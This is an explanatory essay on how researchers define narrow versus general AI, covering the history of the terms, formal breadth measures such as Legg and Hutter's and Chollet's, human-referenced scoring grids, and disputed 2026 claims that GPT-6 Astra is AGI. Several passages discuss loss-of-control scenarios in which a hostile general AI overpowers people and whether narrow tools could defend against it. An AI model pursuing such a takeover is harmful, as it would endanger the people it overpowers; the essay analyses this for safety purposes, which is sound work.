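# Definitions of narrow and general AI by breadth, planning horizon and unobserved domains

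## What the words "narrow" and "general" are meant to separate

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) call a system "narrow" if it does one kind of work, such as playing chess or recognising speech, and "general" if it can do many kinds, roughly as a person can. Writers use different criteria to draw this distinction. Some count the kinds of work a system already does well. Others consider how readily it learns a new kind, how far ahead it plans, or whether it acts where people cannot follow what it is doing. A system can be narrow by one criterion and general by another. The distinction between narrow and general matters a good deal in the safety debate over whether people with narrow AI tools could defend themselves against a general AI that had turned against them.

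### Basic terms

An agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings, called its environment, and acts on them. For a chess program, the environment is the board and the opponent, and the actions are the legal moves. The agent's policy is the rule that determines which action it takes in each situation. A policy can be a short list of instructions, but in most current systems it is a neural network, a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers that nobody sets by hand.

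Training sets those numbers. In reinforcement learning, one common form of training, the agent acts, a program or a person gives the result a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. A chess program might receive 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, and 0 for a draw or any move before the last.

A goal is an outcome that a system acts to bring about. It shows in how the system behaves after training, and it may not match the reward, which is a number that developers assign during training. If developers reward a model for answers that users rate highly, the finished model may aim to be right or to please people.

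A domain is a class of tasks or environments that share structure, such as board games, protein design or company strategy. Domains have no natural borders, so "text" can count as one domain or as thousands. Much of the argument over whether language models are general starts with that choice.

### Where the words came from

Researchers were trying to build general programs before the terms "narrow" and "general" AI came into use. In the late 1950s Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon built the General Problem Solver, which tried to separate the method of solving problems from knowledge of any particular problem. The program compared the current situation with the desired one, picked out a difference, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If the operation could not yet be applied, the program treated making it applicable as a new sub-problem. The same procedure worked on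 proofs in logic and on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. The method was therefore general in a sense, but the program could not take up a new problem until a person had written out, in its notation, the problem, the permitted operations and the differences that each operation reduced.

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, spoke about generality in his 1971 Turing Award lecture but never published the lecture. In a 1986 postscript, *Generality in Artificial Intelligence*, he admitted that he had been unable to put his thoughts on the subject into satisfactory written form. He wrote that AI programs had plainly lacked generality in 1971 and even in 1958, and that he did not think a solution was much closer in 1986.

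The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) is in the paper *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud warned that either molecular manufacturing or military production run entirely by advanced AI would destabilise a confrontation between evenly matched powers, because each would feel pressure to start its build-up first. By AGI he meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace a human mind in almost any part of industrial or military operations. The paper had little influence on the vocabulary of AI research, and others came up with the same phrase independently a few years later.

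Around 2002 Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin needed a title for a book they were editing on AI with broad abilities at the human level and beyond. The futurist Ray Kurzweil was then using "strong AI" for roughly that idea, with "narrow AI" as its opposite. The pairing bothered Goertzel, he explained in his 2011 blog post *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, because the natural opposite of "strong" is "weak", and IBM's chess computer Deep Blue was narrow but rather strong at chess. His working title was "Real AI", but he dropped it as too edgy because narrow AI is real AI too, he said in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence", and Goertzel accepted it without much enthusiasm. In the 2011 post he conceded that "general" was a problem, because every real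 system will be better at some kinds of problem than at others.

The new term implied a criticism of other researchers' work. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes it as an attempt to return to the field's original goal, at a time when some researchers thought their colleagues were too absorbed in single tasks such as games. Joanna Bryson, who was working in AI research at the time, calls it "a pejorative" in the same article because it separated computer scientists pursuing a machine that could do everything from those supposedly wasting their time on something smaller.

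The current glossary of LessWrong, a forum where much writing on AI safety first appears, describes a narrow AI as one that works within a fairly small domain, such as chess or driving, and cannot learn the wide variety of tasks that a person can. This definition combines what a system can do now with what it could learn to do. The General Problem Solver had already shown that the two can differ, and the definition does not clearly classify a system that performs in a thousand domains but cannot learn another. The glossary adds that generality comes in degrees, and that large language models have a fair amount of it because the domain of text is so large.

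### Minds and levels of skill

Kurzweil's use of "strong AI" is easily confused with an older one. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle distinguished weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying the mind, from strong AI, the view that a computer running the right program would literally have a mind and understand things. Searle rejected strong AI. In his best-known argument, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. His replies satisfy the people outside, but he still understands no Chinese. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the same position.

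Whether Searle was right has no bearing on whether a system is narrow or general. One can imagine a chess program that has experiences, or a machine that does every human job without having any. A question about conflict depends on what a system can do and what it acts to bring about. Searle's argument places no limit on either, since the man in the room gives good answers.

Level of skill is also separate from generality. In *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026), Musser points out that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were general but barely articulate. He says people increasingly confuse the two, using "AGI" to mean superintelligence, which is intelligence far above the human level.

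### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but left it to users to decide whether Astra met the definition. He ended the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, as it once had in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft. He called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to press reports quoted in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026). Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, which had supplied the chips used to train Astra, wrote that AGI had arrived. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again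 he's selling GPUs* noted that this was his second such announcement that year.

Neither man named a definition, a test or a threshold, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) pointed out. OpenAI's charter does define AGI, as "autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", and elsewhere the company has written of systems "generally smarter than humans". Rebecca Johnson, a specialist in AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objected to both descriptions in Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, institutions and regulation, and that "smarter" does not specify which humans, at what tasks, or with which tools.

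The people who disagreed about Astra were often applying different criteria, so the following three views could all be correct. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who was judging by range, told Musser that AGI came with the first systems to master language, because the set of things one could ask of them became open-ended. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, withheld the label because of how such systems learn. He thought a truly intelligent system should not have to read the entire internet first. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales set the bar at all human cognitive abilities. He told Information Age he was confident that people would find trivial things an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot.

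It was also not entirely clear which system was being discussed. Within days of the claims, OpenAI announced a result on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. OpenAI said that a more capable internal model produced the proof and that Astra then helped to formalise and check it. The AGI Society reasonably concluded that abilities spread over several systems do not all belong to one of them. Anyone who counts domains first has to decide what counts as a single system, which is not obvious when AI agents work in teams.

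Better definitions would not end every dispute. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models under human direction, found that people with similar training who look at the same data still reach very different conclusions, even when they share a definition. But wording can also change forecasts considerably. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that the report cites, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, and the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116. Automation also requires businesses to adopt the machines, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole 69-year gap. Sarma and colleagues define AGI by measurable performance on tasks and leave out whether a system pursues goals on its own. That may be the right choice for forecasting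 economic effects, but the pursuit of goals is a large part of the problem when the question is about hostile AI.

### Four criteria and five cases

Four criteria recur in these arguments. Breadth of performance is the number and variety of domains in which a system already does well, and researchers have proposed formal measures of it. Breadth of learning is how readily a system learns to perform well in domains new to it. Planning horizon is how far ahead a system plans, which can mean how far off the outcomes it aims at are, how long a task it can finish, or the span of actions over which it was rewarded in training. Access to unobserved domains is whether a system perceives or acts on parts of the world that its human overseers cannot see or cannot assess.

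Five cases make it possible to compare the criteria.

- AlphaZero is a program that DeepMind presented in 2017. It learned chess, shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) and Go by playing against itself, with only the rules to start from. One training method served for all three games, but each game needed its own training run and produced its own network. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before each move, and its reward in training came only from the final result.
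- A spacecraft trajectory planner is software that calculates when a probe should fire its engines and which planets it should swing past to save fuel. The Cassini probe took nearly seven years to reach Saturn, by way of Venus twice, Earth and Jupiter, so a plan of this kind pays off long after the calculation ends. Engineers can check the route against the equations of motion before launch.
- A language model answering one question receives a single request and returns a single reply, without tools and without any later contact. The question may concern tax law, Latin grammar or a skin rash. When the reply is complete, so is the job.
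- An automated trading system buys and sells securities, often within a fraction of a second, to make a profit over anything from moments to days. Its owners can read the records afterwards but cannot follow the trades as they happen, and much of its environment consists of other companies' trading programs.
- An agent that runs a company hires people, sets prices, negotiates, and decides which business to be in five years from now. It is the most speculative of the five, though Huang claimed in March 2026 that an AI could run a billion-dollar company (just not Nvidia), as TechSpot recalled.

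Breadth and a long planning horizon do not always go together. The trajectory planner looks years ahead but performs only one task, while the language model can discuss almost any subject but finishes its work within a minute.

### Why the criterion matters in a conflict

Gubrud worried about states fighting one another with advanced machines. In the scenario researchers call loss of control, AI systems pursue their own goals and overpower humanity. One hopeful reply is that people would have AI tools too. If those tools were narrow enough to trust, people using them might match a general AI without having to build one.

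How good that reply is depends on what the tools lack. If they lack breadth, and each works in only one domain, people could collect many of them, such as one for network defence, another for protein design and another for logistics. But people may not be able to coordinate the collection as fast as a single system with all those skills could act. If the tools cannot learn, the collection looks more fragile, because an opponent could move the contest to something nobody had built a tool for.

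Tools that are narrow only in planning horizon would leave people much better off. They could match the hostile system's breadth and skill on any task that ends soon, so its only advantage would be whatever long plans add. Limits on access would instead weaken people's position. If developers use trustworthy tools only where people can watch and check them, people will have no such tools in the places where a hostile system is freest to act, and extra skill elsewhere may not make up for that.

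The word "narrow" can also change meaning partway through an argument. Someone may call narrow AI safe while thinking of a trajectory planner, then call it powerful enough to defend humanity while thinking of a language model. Each claim may be true of its own example, but the argument that narrow AI could safely defend humanity works only if both are true of the same kind of tool.

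## Breadth as performance across many domains

Breadth of performance is the most familiar way to distinguish narrow AI from general AI. Measuring breadth requires a list of domains and a weight for each, and researchers have disagreed about both. One approach includes every environment that a computer could simulate, while most others start from the range of things people can do.

### A measure over all environments

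Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, collected definitions of intelligence from many experts and condensed them into the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". (This is the same Shane Legg who had suggested the name "artificial general intelligence".) They then turned the phrase into a formula that gives any agent a single number:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ in E

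Here π is the agent's policy and μ is an environment, such as a game of chess. E is the set of all environments that a computer program can describe and in which the total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, so it lies between 0 and 1. Σ sums the results over every environment in E, and the total, Υ (upsilon), is the agent's "universal intelligence".

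K(μ) is the complexity of the environment μ, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short program can print it in a loop, whereas a typical random string of the same length has no short program. Each environment's weight in the total is 2^(−K(μ)), which halves with each extra bit of complexity.

Some environments have to count for more than others, because there are infinitely many of them. Legg and Hutter gave simple ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations, known as Occam's razor, as part of intelligence. On an intelligence test, the expected answer after 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although a polynomial can fit the same four numbers and continue with 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports using a wide range of environments but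 rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way.

Specialised systems do badly on this measure. Deep Blue scores very high in chess, but chess has a small weight because it is complex, and Deep Blue scores little anywhere else. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which action has brought the most reward after each observation. That program would play chess terribly, but it could learn some pattern in a huge number of simple environments. They are less sure how people would score, because human brains are rather specialised for the human senses.

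AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had defined earlier, gets the highest possible score. It considers every environment it might be in, weights each by simplicity, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it, and it would be a poor choice for many actual jobs because it starts with no knowledge of Earth. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) says that nobody would want to ride in a car that AIXI drove, although Google's self-driving system would do worse than AIXI in environments unrelated to driving.

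Nobody can calculate the universal intelligence measure, Υ, exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) looked for a practical substitute and noted that the measure is only "asymptotically computable", meaning that a computer can keep improving its estimate but never reach a guaranteed final answer.

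### How the ranking depends on the reference machine

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. Legg and Hutter therefore measure all lengths on one reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The choice of machine can determine which of two agents scores higher.

Suppose there are only three environments. A specialist earns the full value of 1 in environment A and nothing in the other two. A generalist earns 0.5 in each. Two reference machines assign the complexities differently:

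| Environment | Complexity and weight, machine 1 | Complexity and weight, machine 2 | Specialist's value | Generalist's value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 bits, 0.25 | 5 bits, 0.031 | 1 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 bits, 0.125 | 3 bits, 0.125 | 0 | 0.5 |
| C | 5 bits, 0.031 | 2 bits, 0.25 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Total score Υ | | | 0.25 on machine 1, 0.031 on machine 2 | 0.203 on both |

On machine 1, the specialist beats the other agent by 0.25 to 0.203 because it is good at the environment with the shortest description. On machine 2, the same two agents score 0.031 and 0.203, so the specialist loses.

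The choice of machine affects the weights, although it is harmless for many purposes. One machine can imitate another by running a translation program first, so the complexity K of anything differs between the two by at most the length of the translator. That difference hardly matters when the descriptions are long, but even a few bits multiply or divide the weight. In the example, three bits change a weight by a factor of eight.

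Legg and Hutter acknowledged that using a different machine could change how agents rank. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machines were simple. The generalist in the example fits that expectation, since its score does not change.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed that a poorly chosen reference machine can badly distort the scores. For any version of AIXI, they can construct a measure that gives it a score close to 0 while some other agent scores close to 1. They take the first action that AIXI would choose and describe an environment in which this action leads to zero reward forever, while any other first action leads to full reward forever. They then put almost all the weight on that environment. A similar construction gives a very high score to almost any behaviour, including the policy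 of doing nothing. Hutter had co-invented the measure, and he and Leike concluded that the score is "entirely subjective".

A defender of the formula can reply that these machines are contrived. Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural, but nobody has a good definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried to derive one in 2010 from how easily machines can simulate each other, but the equation he needed to solve had no solution. One could require a short translator to some standard machine, but then someone has to choose the standard machine. The formula still expresses clearly what breadth means, but it does not provide a neutral ranking of agents.

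### Optimisation across domains

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, defines intelligence without a formula, as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Optimisation here means steering the future towards outcomes the agent prefers, and it is efficient if it uses little time, computation and material. MIRI's *What is Intelligence?* (2013) uses the similar term "optimization power" for the concept behind Legg and Hutter's definition.

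Yudkowsky explains the cross-domain part with animals. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but neither can do the other's work. A person can watch both and then build a dam with a honeycomb structure. Evolution also works across domains, since it produced both the bee and the beaver, but it is extremely inefficient because it needs millions of real trials.

His other example, which bears directly on conflict, is Deep Blue's win over Garry Kasparov at chess. Deep Blue won only because Kasparov agreed to stick to chess. If Kasparov had been free to use any means, he could have knocked the computer off the table, which takes almost no skill but which Deep Blue could neither foresee nor resist. A broad opponent can therefore beat a much more skilled narrow one by moving the contest outside the narrow one's domain. The example assumes that the narrow system is on its own, whereas Deep Blue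 had engineers who could have put the computer back.

### People as the yardstick

*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris et al., 2023) rates AI systems separately on breadth and skill. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The skill levels are relative to people. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one reaches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, and a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. On these scales, AlphaZero is a superhuman narrow system and ChatGPT is an emerging general one.

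*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) adds a "broad" column between the grid's narrow and general columns, for systems that handle diverse tasks in several domains without covering the whole range. The comparison with skilled people also sets a high bar. The writer Benjamin Todd observes in *Do we already have AGI?* that employers hire specialists for most jobs, not people picked at random. He adds that even the 2025 update of the grid rated current systems as emerging AGI, not yet competent AGI, though that was before GPT-6 Astra.

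Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, treat generality as a matter of degree. Their scale starts at zero, for a system that can do nothing in any domain, and has five levels above it:

1. The agent masters one specific task, such as a single game, and cannot carry its skill over even to close relatives.
2. It masters a set of closely related tasks, such as board games.
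3. It works in several domains that call for different abilities, for example linguistic, logical and creative ones.
4. It works in the majority of human cognitive domains.
5. It can do every human cognitive task.

They put AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, at level 1, a Waymo self-driving car at level 2, and ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at level 3. The scale is coarse, since those two language models differ a good deal in skill. It is also unclear why driving counts as a bundle of tasks and Go as a single one, since Go could be divided into openings, local fights and endgames.

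Kasirzadeh and Gabriel score generality separately from autonomy, the power to affect the surroundings, and the complexity of an agent's goals. A narrow system can do a lot in the world without supervision. The Waymo car, for example, is less general than ChatGPT-3.5 but scores higher on the other three scales, with a 4 on each.

### Ten cognitive domains

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) propose the most detailed human-centred measure in *A Definition of AGI*. They define AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. To list these abilities, they adapted Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human abilities that psychologists drew up from a century of test results by looking at which tests the same people tend to do well on. The measure has ten domains worth ten points each.

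| Domain | Examples of what the tests cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, geometry, calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Unfamiliar problems, planning, other people's beliefs | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
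| Long-term memory storage | Retaining what happened in earlier sessions | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, not inventing facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and generating images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Reading, reacting, comparing | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

Because the list is fixed in advance, a developer cannot quietly drop the domains in which a system fails. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an audit of AGI definitions, rates this as a strength. It also points out that the measure covers known domains and does not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues describe the tasks but supply no single automatic test, so two people could grade the same model differently.

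The measure also caps the score for each domain. GPT-5 already has full marks for mathematics, so further progress in mathematics cannot raise its total, even if the model far surpasses an educated adult. The cap suits a definition of human-level AI, but it makes the total a poor guide to how powerful a system is, because a model could become far better than any person at something important and still score near 57.

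As of August 2026, Hendrycks and colleagues' website for the measure had no scores for models newer than GPT-5. Google DeepMind's *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) argues that existing efforts still do not cover all of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people, and proposes another taxonomy.

### GPT-6 Astra against the proposed tests

After the claims of September 2026, the AGI Society compared GPT-6 Astra against proposed tests of general intelligence, from Alan Turing's imitation game onward, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. It found that no test is generally accepted. The society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the imitation game and for the Lovelace Test, which requires a machine to create something its designers cannot explain. The comparison also includes ten very different tasks compiled by Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage. Marcus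 and Brundage would take success on at least eight as strong evidence that a system has general intelligence.

The benchmark scores OpenAI reported for Astra vary widely. The model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests computer use. It scored 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test.

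It is hard to judge breadth from these figures, because most of the tests concern work that people do at a computer and the percentages have no common scale. Humanity's Last Exam consists of expert questions from many fields, so 57.2% may be more than any one person could score, while a lower score on another test might mean that Astra fails at things an office worker does every day. Toby Walsh told Information Age that the "general" in AGI probably means there will never be a single test.

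Astra is clearly much broader than AlphaZero or Deep Blue, probably by any measure. The published scores do not establish whether it is as broad as a person.

### Counting and weighting domains

Whether a language model counts as general can depend on whether text is treated as one domain or thousands. If text is one domain, a model that handles only text is about as narrow as a program for board games. Hendrycks and colleagues take an intermediate position. They count reading and writing as one domain out of ten, but a system confined to text could also earn points for general knowledge, mathematics and on-the-spot reasoning.

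Even papers that use the same theory differ in how many domains they include. Hendrycks and colleagues took ten domains from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, while *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) takes five. To model how AI affects human thinking, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues reduced the ten to two in *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026): acquired knowledge and reasoning in novel situations.

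The scores also weight abilities differently. The LAPITHS score gives half its weight to sensory and motor ability, because human thinking depends so much on having a body. A system with no such ability would get 0.5 out of 1 even with perfect marks for everything else. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and motor skills, so a system without a body could reach 100%. People who disagree about whether such a system is general may simply disagree about how much physical ability should count.

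Domains can be defined by transfer, so that two tasks belong to the same domain if skill at one helps with the other. This fits the idea that a domain is a class of tasks with shared structure. But transfer depends on the learner. Chess and Go were separate domains for AlphaZero, which needed a new network for each, while a person can carry the habit of thinking several moves ahead from one game to the other. A more general learner would divide the same tasks into fewer domains, and so would seem to master fewer of them. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this. He thinks every mind works in some domain, and that the human one is roughly the set of fairly simple processes in a universe with regular laws.

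None of these weights is much help in predicting who would win a conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues give planning one point out of a hundred, the same as keeping a musical beat. That may be fair in a description of the human mind, but planning presumably matters more to a takeover. Legg and Hutter's weights have a similar problem, because a real computer network is a very complex environment, so breaking into one counts for almost nothing in the total. Hendrycks and colleagues treat danger separately. They define "cyberwarfare AI" and "pandemic AI" by the harm each could do, and say that some strategically relevant kinds of AI could arrive before AGI.

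### Uneven ability

GPT-5's total of 57% includes full marks in two domains and zero in another. In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent, whatever it scores elsewhere. Hendrycks and colleagues share this concern. They say a system that scored 90% overall but had no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten domain scores along with the total.

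An average lets a strength make up for a weakness, which other scoring rules do not allow. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) offers one alternative to the plain average. *The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) takes a system's worst result within each family of tasks and grants a level only if the system passes the threshold in every family. Under such a rule, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would keep it at the lowest level. Counting the domains in which it gets at least half marks would give it five out of ten.

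The choice between these rules depends largely on whether a system can work around its weak points. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". A model without long-term memory can reread a very long record of earlier work, and one that invents facts can look up the correct ones. The researchers consider these workarounds brittle, and say that rereading fails for tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. They are right that a workaround hides the underlying gap, but people also rely on notes, and in a conflict it would not matter whether a system remembered a password or had written it down.

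Wang and Ji (2025), in *AGI as Second Being*, object to counting tasks at all. They hold that breadth without depth is only imitation, and that real intelligence requires a system to generate new concepts, reconcile them through reasons and keep a consistent identity over time. This is mostly a claim about what should be called intelligence, since a system that imitates competence well enough can still do useful work or cause harm. The third condition, a consistent identity, also matters in practice, because a system that keeps contradicting itself would struggle to carry out a long plan.

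### The five cases

The trajectory planner does only one thing, so it is narrow on every measure in this section, however well it performs.

AlphaZero is narrow too, but its level on Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale depends on what counts as the system. Each trained network plays one game, which would put it at level 1. The program as a whole plays chess, shogi and Go, which would fit level 2, where Kasirzadeh and Gabriel give board games as an example. The trading system can only trade, though it may do so faster than any human trader. Its level is also unclear, because shares, bonds and currencies could count as one domain or three.

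The language model answering one question is general by this criterion because breadth depends on what the system could do if asked, even though a single reply uses very little of its range. Restricting the model to one reply rules out any points for long-term memory storage, but GPT-5 scored zero there even without that restriction.

The agent that runs a company has to write, calculate, negotiate and judge people, so it would be at least level 3 and arguably level 4. The variety of this work seems a better guide to the agent's breadth than its job title, though someone going by the title could still call it narrow, because running a company is one job.

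A collection of narrow tools is harder to classify. Legg and Hutter's formula does not restrict how an agent works internally, so a switchboard that recognises each problem and passes it to the right specialist counts as one agent. In the worked example, a switchboard with three specialists, each perfect in its own environment, would score 0.406 on either machine, twice the generalist's score. Breadth of performance alone therefore gives no reason to think that people with enough narrow tools would be weaker than a general AI. Any disadvantage would have to come from slow coordination or gaps in the collection.

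## Breadth as the ability to learn new domains

A list of the domains a system has mastered doesn't show how it mastered them. Engineers can give a machine almost any single skill with enough data, or by writing enough of the answer into the program beforehand. Some researchers therefore judge breadth by how efficiently a system learns new skills. Similarly, someone who can learn any language in a month will be more useful than someone who already speaks four, if they are in a country whose language neither of them speaks.

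### Chollet's definition

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", given its priors, its experience and the generalisation difficulty of the tasks. Under this definition, skill is only the output of intelligence.

Priors are what the system knows about a task before it starts learning. A chess program that comes with a library of openings has strong priors for chess. Experience is the information about the task that the system receives while learning, for instance from games or worked examples. Information counts as experience only if it is relevant and new to the system.

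Generalisation difficulty is how far the test departs from the training. Chollet measures it with program lengths, as Legg and Hutter measured complexity. The measure starts with the shortest program that handles the training situations and counts how much must be added for it to handle the test as well. This addition is divided by the length of the program that handles both. The result is 0 if the training solution already suffices and close to 1 if it is almost no help.

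For a single task, leaving out some weights, the definition comes to this:

intelligence = generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)

Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.2. The first needs 0.8 units of experience, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 0.6. The second needs 2.8 units, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.2 + 2.8) = 0.2. Someone who saw only their final performance could not tell them apart. The full definition averages these scores over a chosen scope of tasks. Like Legg and Hutter's measure, it depends on the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly.

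One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the broad everyday idea of intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but finds it hard to deny that efficient learning is one manifestation of intelligence. This weaker claim is enough for sorting systems into narrow and general.

According to *On the link between conscious function and general intelligence* (2022), a system that is more intelligent in Chollet's sense is also more general, because it can apply its intelligence to more skills. But a system could learn board games very quickly and be hopeless at everything else, so this conclusion depends on which tasks are in scope. For this reason, Chollet ties every measurement to a scope. He also thinks researchers should compare people with general AI systems that start from similar priors.

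### AlphaZero and the rocket

AlphaZero is a hard case for any definition based on learning. It starts learning each game with a neural network whose weights are random. Before each move, the network picks out promising continuations and estimates who is winning, and a search program uses this to look further ahead. The search usually finds better moves than the network alone, so training adjusts the network towards the search's choices and the final result of the game. The improved network then makes later searches better.

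AlphaZero learned chess in about nine hours by playing some 44 million games against itself, far more than any person could play in a lifetime. Although the training took little time, AlphaZero is a slow learner by Chollet's measure, which is based on the amount of experience a learner needs.

The same algorithm cannot learn to design a rocket. It needs exact rules so that it can look ahead without error, a fixed list of legal moves, and millions of games that each end in a clear result and take very few resources to play. A rocket designer has approximate simulations, an open-ended set of choices, and tests that can destroy the hardware.

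Engineers can sometimes turn a problem into the kind of game that AlphaZero needs. In 2022 DeepMind recast the search for faster ways to multiply matrices (grids of numbers) as a single-player game, and AlphaTensor, a system based on AlphaZero, found methods that improved on the best known ones for some matrix sizes. Someone might do the same for the shape of a rocket nozzle. But in each case a person must recognize that the problem can be played as a game and work out the moves and the score, which is a large part of learning a new domain. The General Problem Solver needed similar help in the 1950s.

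Whether AlphaZero is narrow depends on whether one classifies the trained network, the learning algorithm, or the algorithm together with its engineers. The trained chess network is completely narrow, since it no longer learns and could not make a sensible move in shogi. The learning algorithm is general across a family of board games but narrow outside it. AlphaZero together with its engineers can learn rocket design, but so can the engineers without AlphaZero. Counting a tool's users as part of the system would make even a pocket calculator general.

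Chollet deals with part of this problem by asking whether a situation is new to the developers as well as to the system. If the developers anticipated it, success may reflect their foresight. Whether to count engineers as part of the system still depends on the question. They should be counted when predicting what people could do with AlphaZero, and their pace limits how quickly it enters a new domain. If the question is what a program could do against people's wishes, the engineers should be left out, because they would presumably stop helping.

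### Who does the adapting

In *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence*, Boris Kriuk (2026) includes the work engineers do in his definition of an adaptive system. He counts hyperparameters, the settings that a person chooses and the system does not learn from data, such as the size of a network or how strongly each example changes it. He estimates that a typical applied project has at least fifty and sometimes several hundred. He calls a system adaptive to the extent that it needs no hyperparameters and still performs competitively on a diverse range of tasks.

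This gives four stages. In narrow systems, people choose many of the settings, called hyperparameters. Automated systems tune those settings with a second program, which has settings of its own. Adaptive systems leave no settings for people to choose, and general systems also form their own goals. Kriuk acknowledges that no system without hyperparameters exists today.

He concludes that making foundation models larger has produced only "broader narrow intelligence". Foundation models are large models trained on broad data and used for many purposes. He accepts that they cover a huge range of tasks, but objects that people still adapt them to each one by writing prompts, training them further, or choosing which documents they should consult. He also points out that the models cannot change their own structure. For example, a language model cannot turn itself into a decision tree, a simple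 branching set of rules, when a problem suits one.

Kriuk correctly identifies human work that benchmark scores do not show, but this does not establish that foundation models are narrow. Developers make most of the choices on Kriuk's list once, before or during training, and the finished model then handles a very large number of tasks. A foundation model may require more human decisions in total than a chess program, but it may need only one sentence of instructions for each new task. Counting human interventions for each new deployment would capture Kriuk's idea better than counting settings, and many foundation models would do well on that measure.

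If a prompt explains how to solve the problem, the person who wrote it has done some of the adapting, but a model that is only told what the user wants needs no more help than a new employee would. The point about structure seems even weaker, because a brain does not turn into a decision tree either, and a model that can run code can write a decision tree and use it.

### What ARC-AGI-3 tests

ARC Prize, a foundation Chollet co-founded, runs a series of tests based on his view of intelligence. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, the foundation defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The third test, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small turn-based games without instructions.

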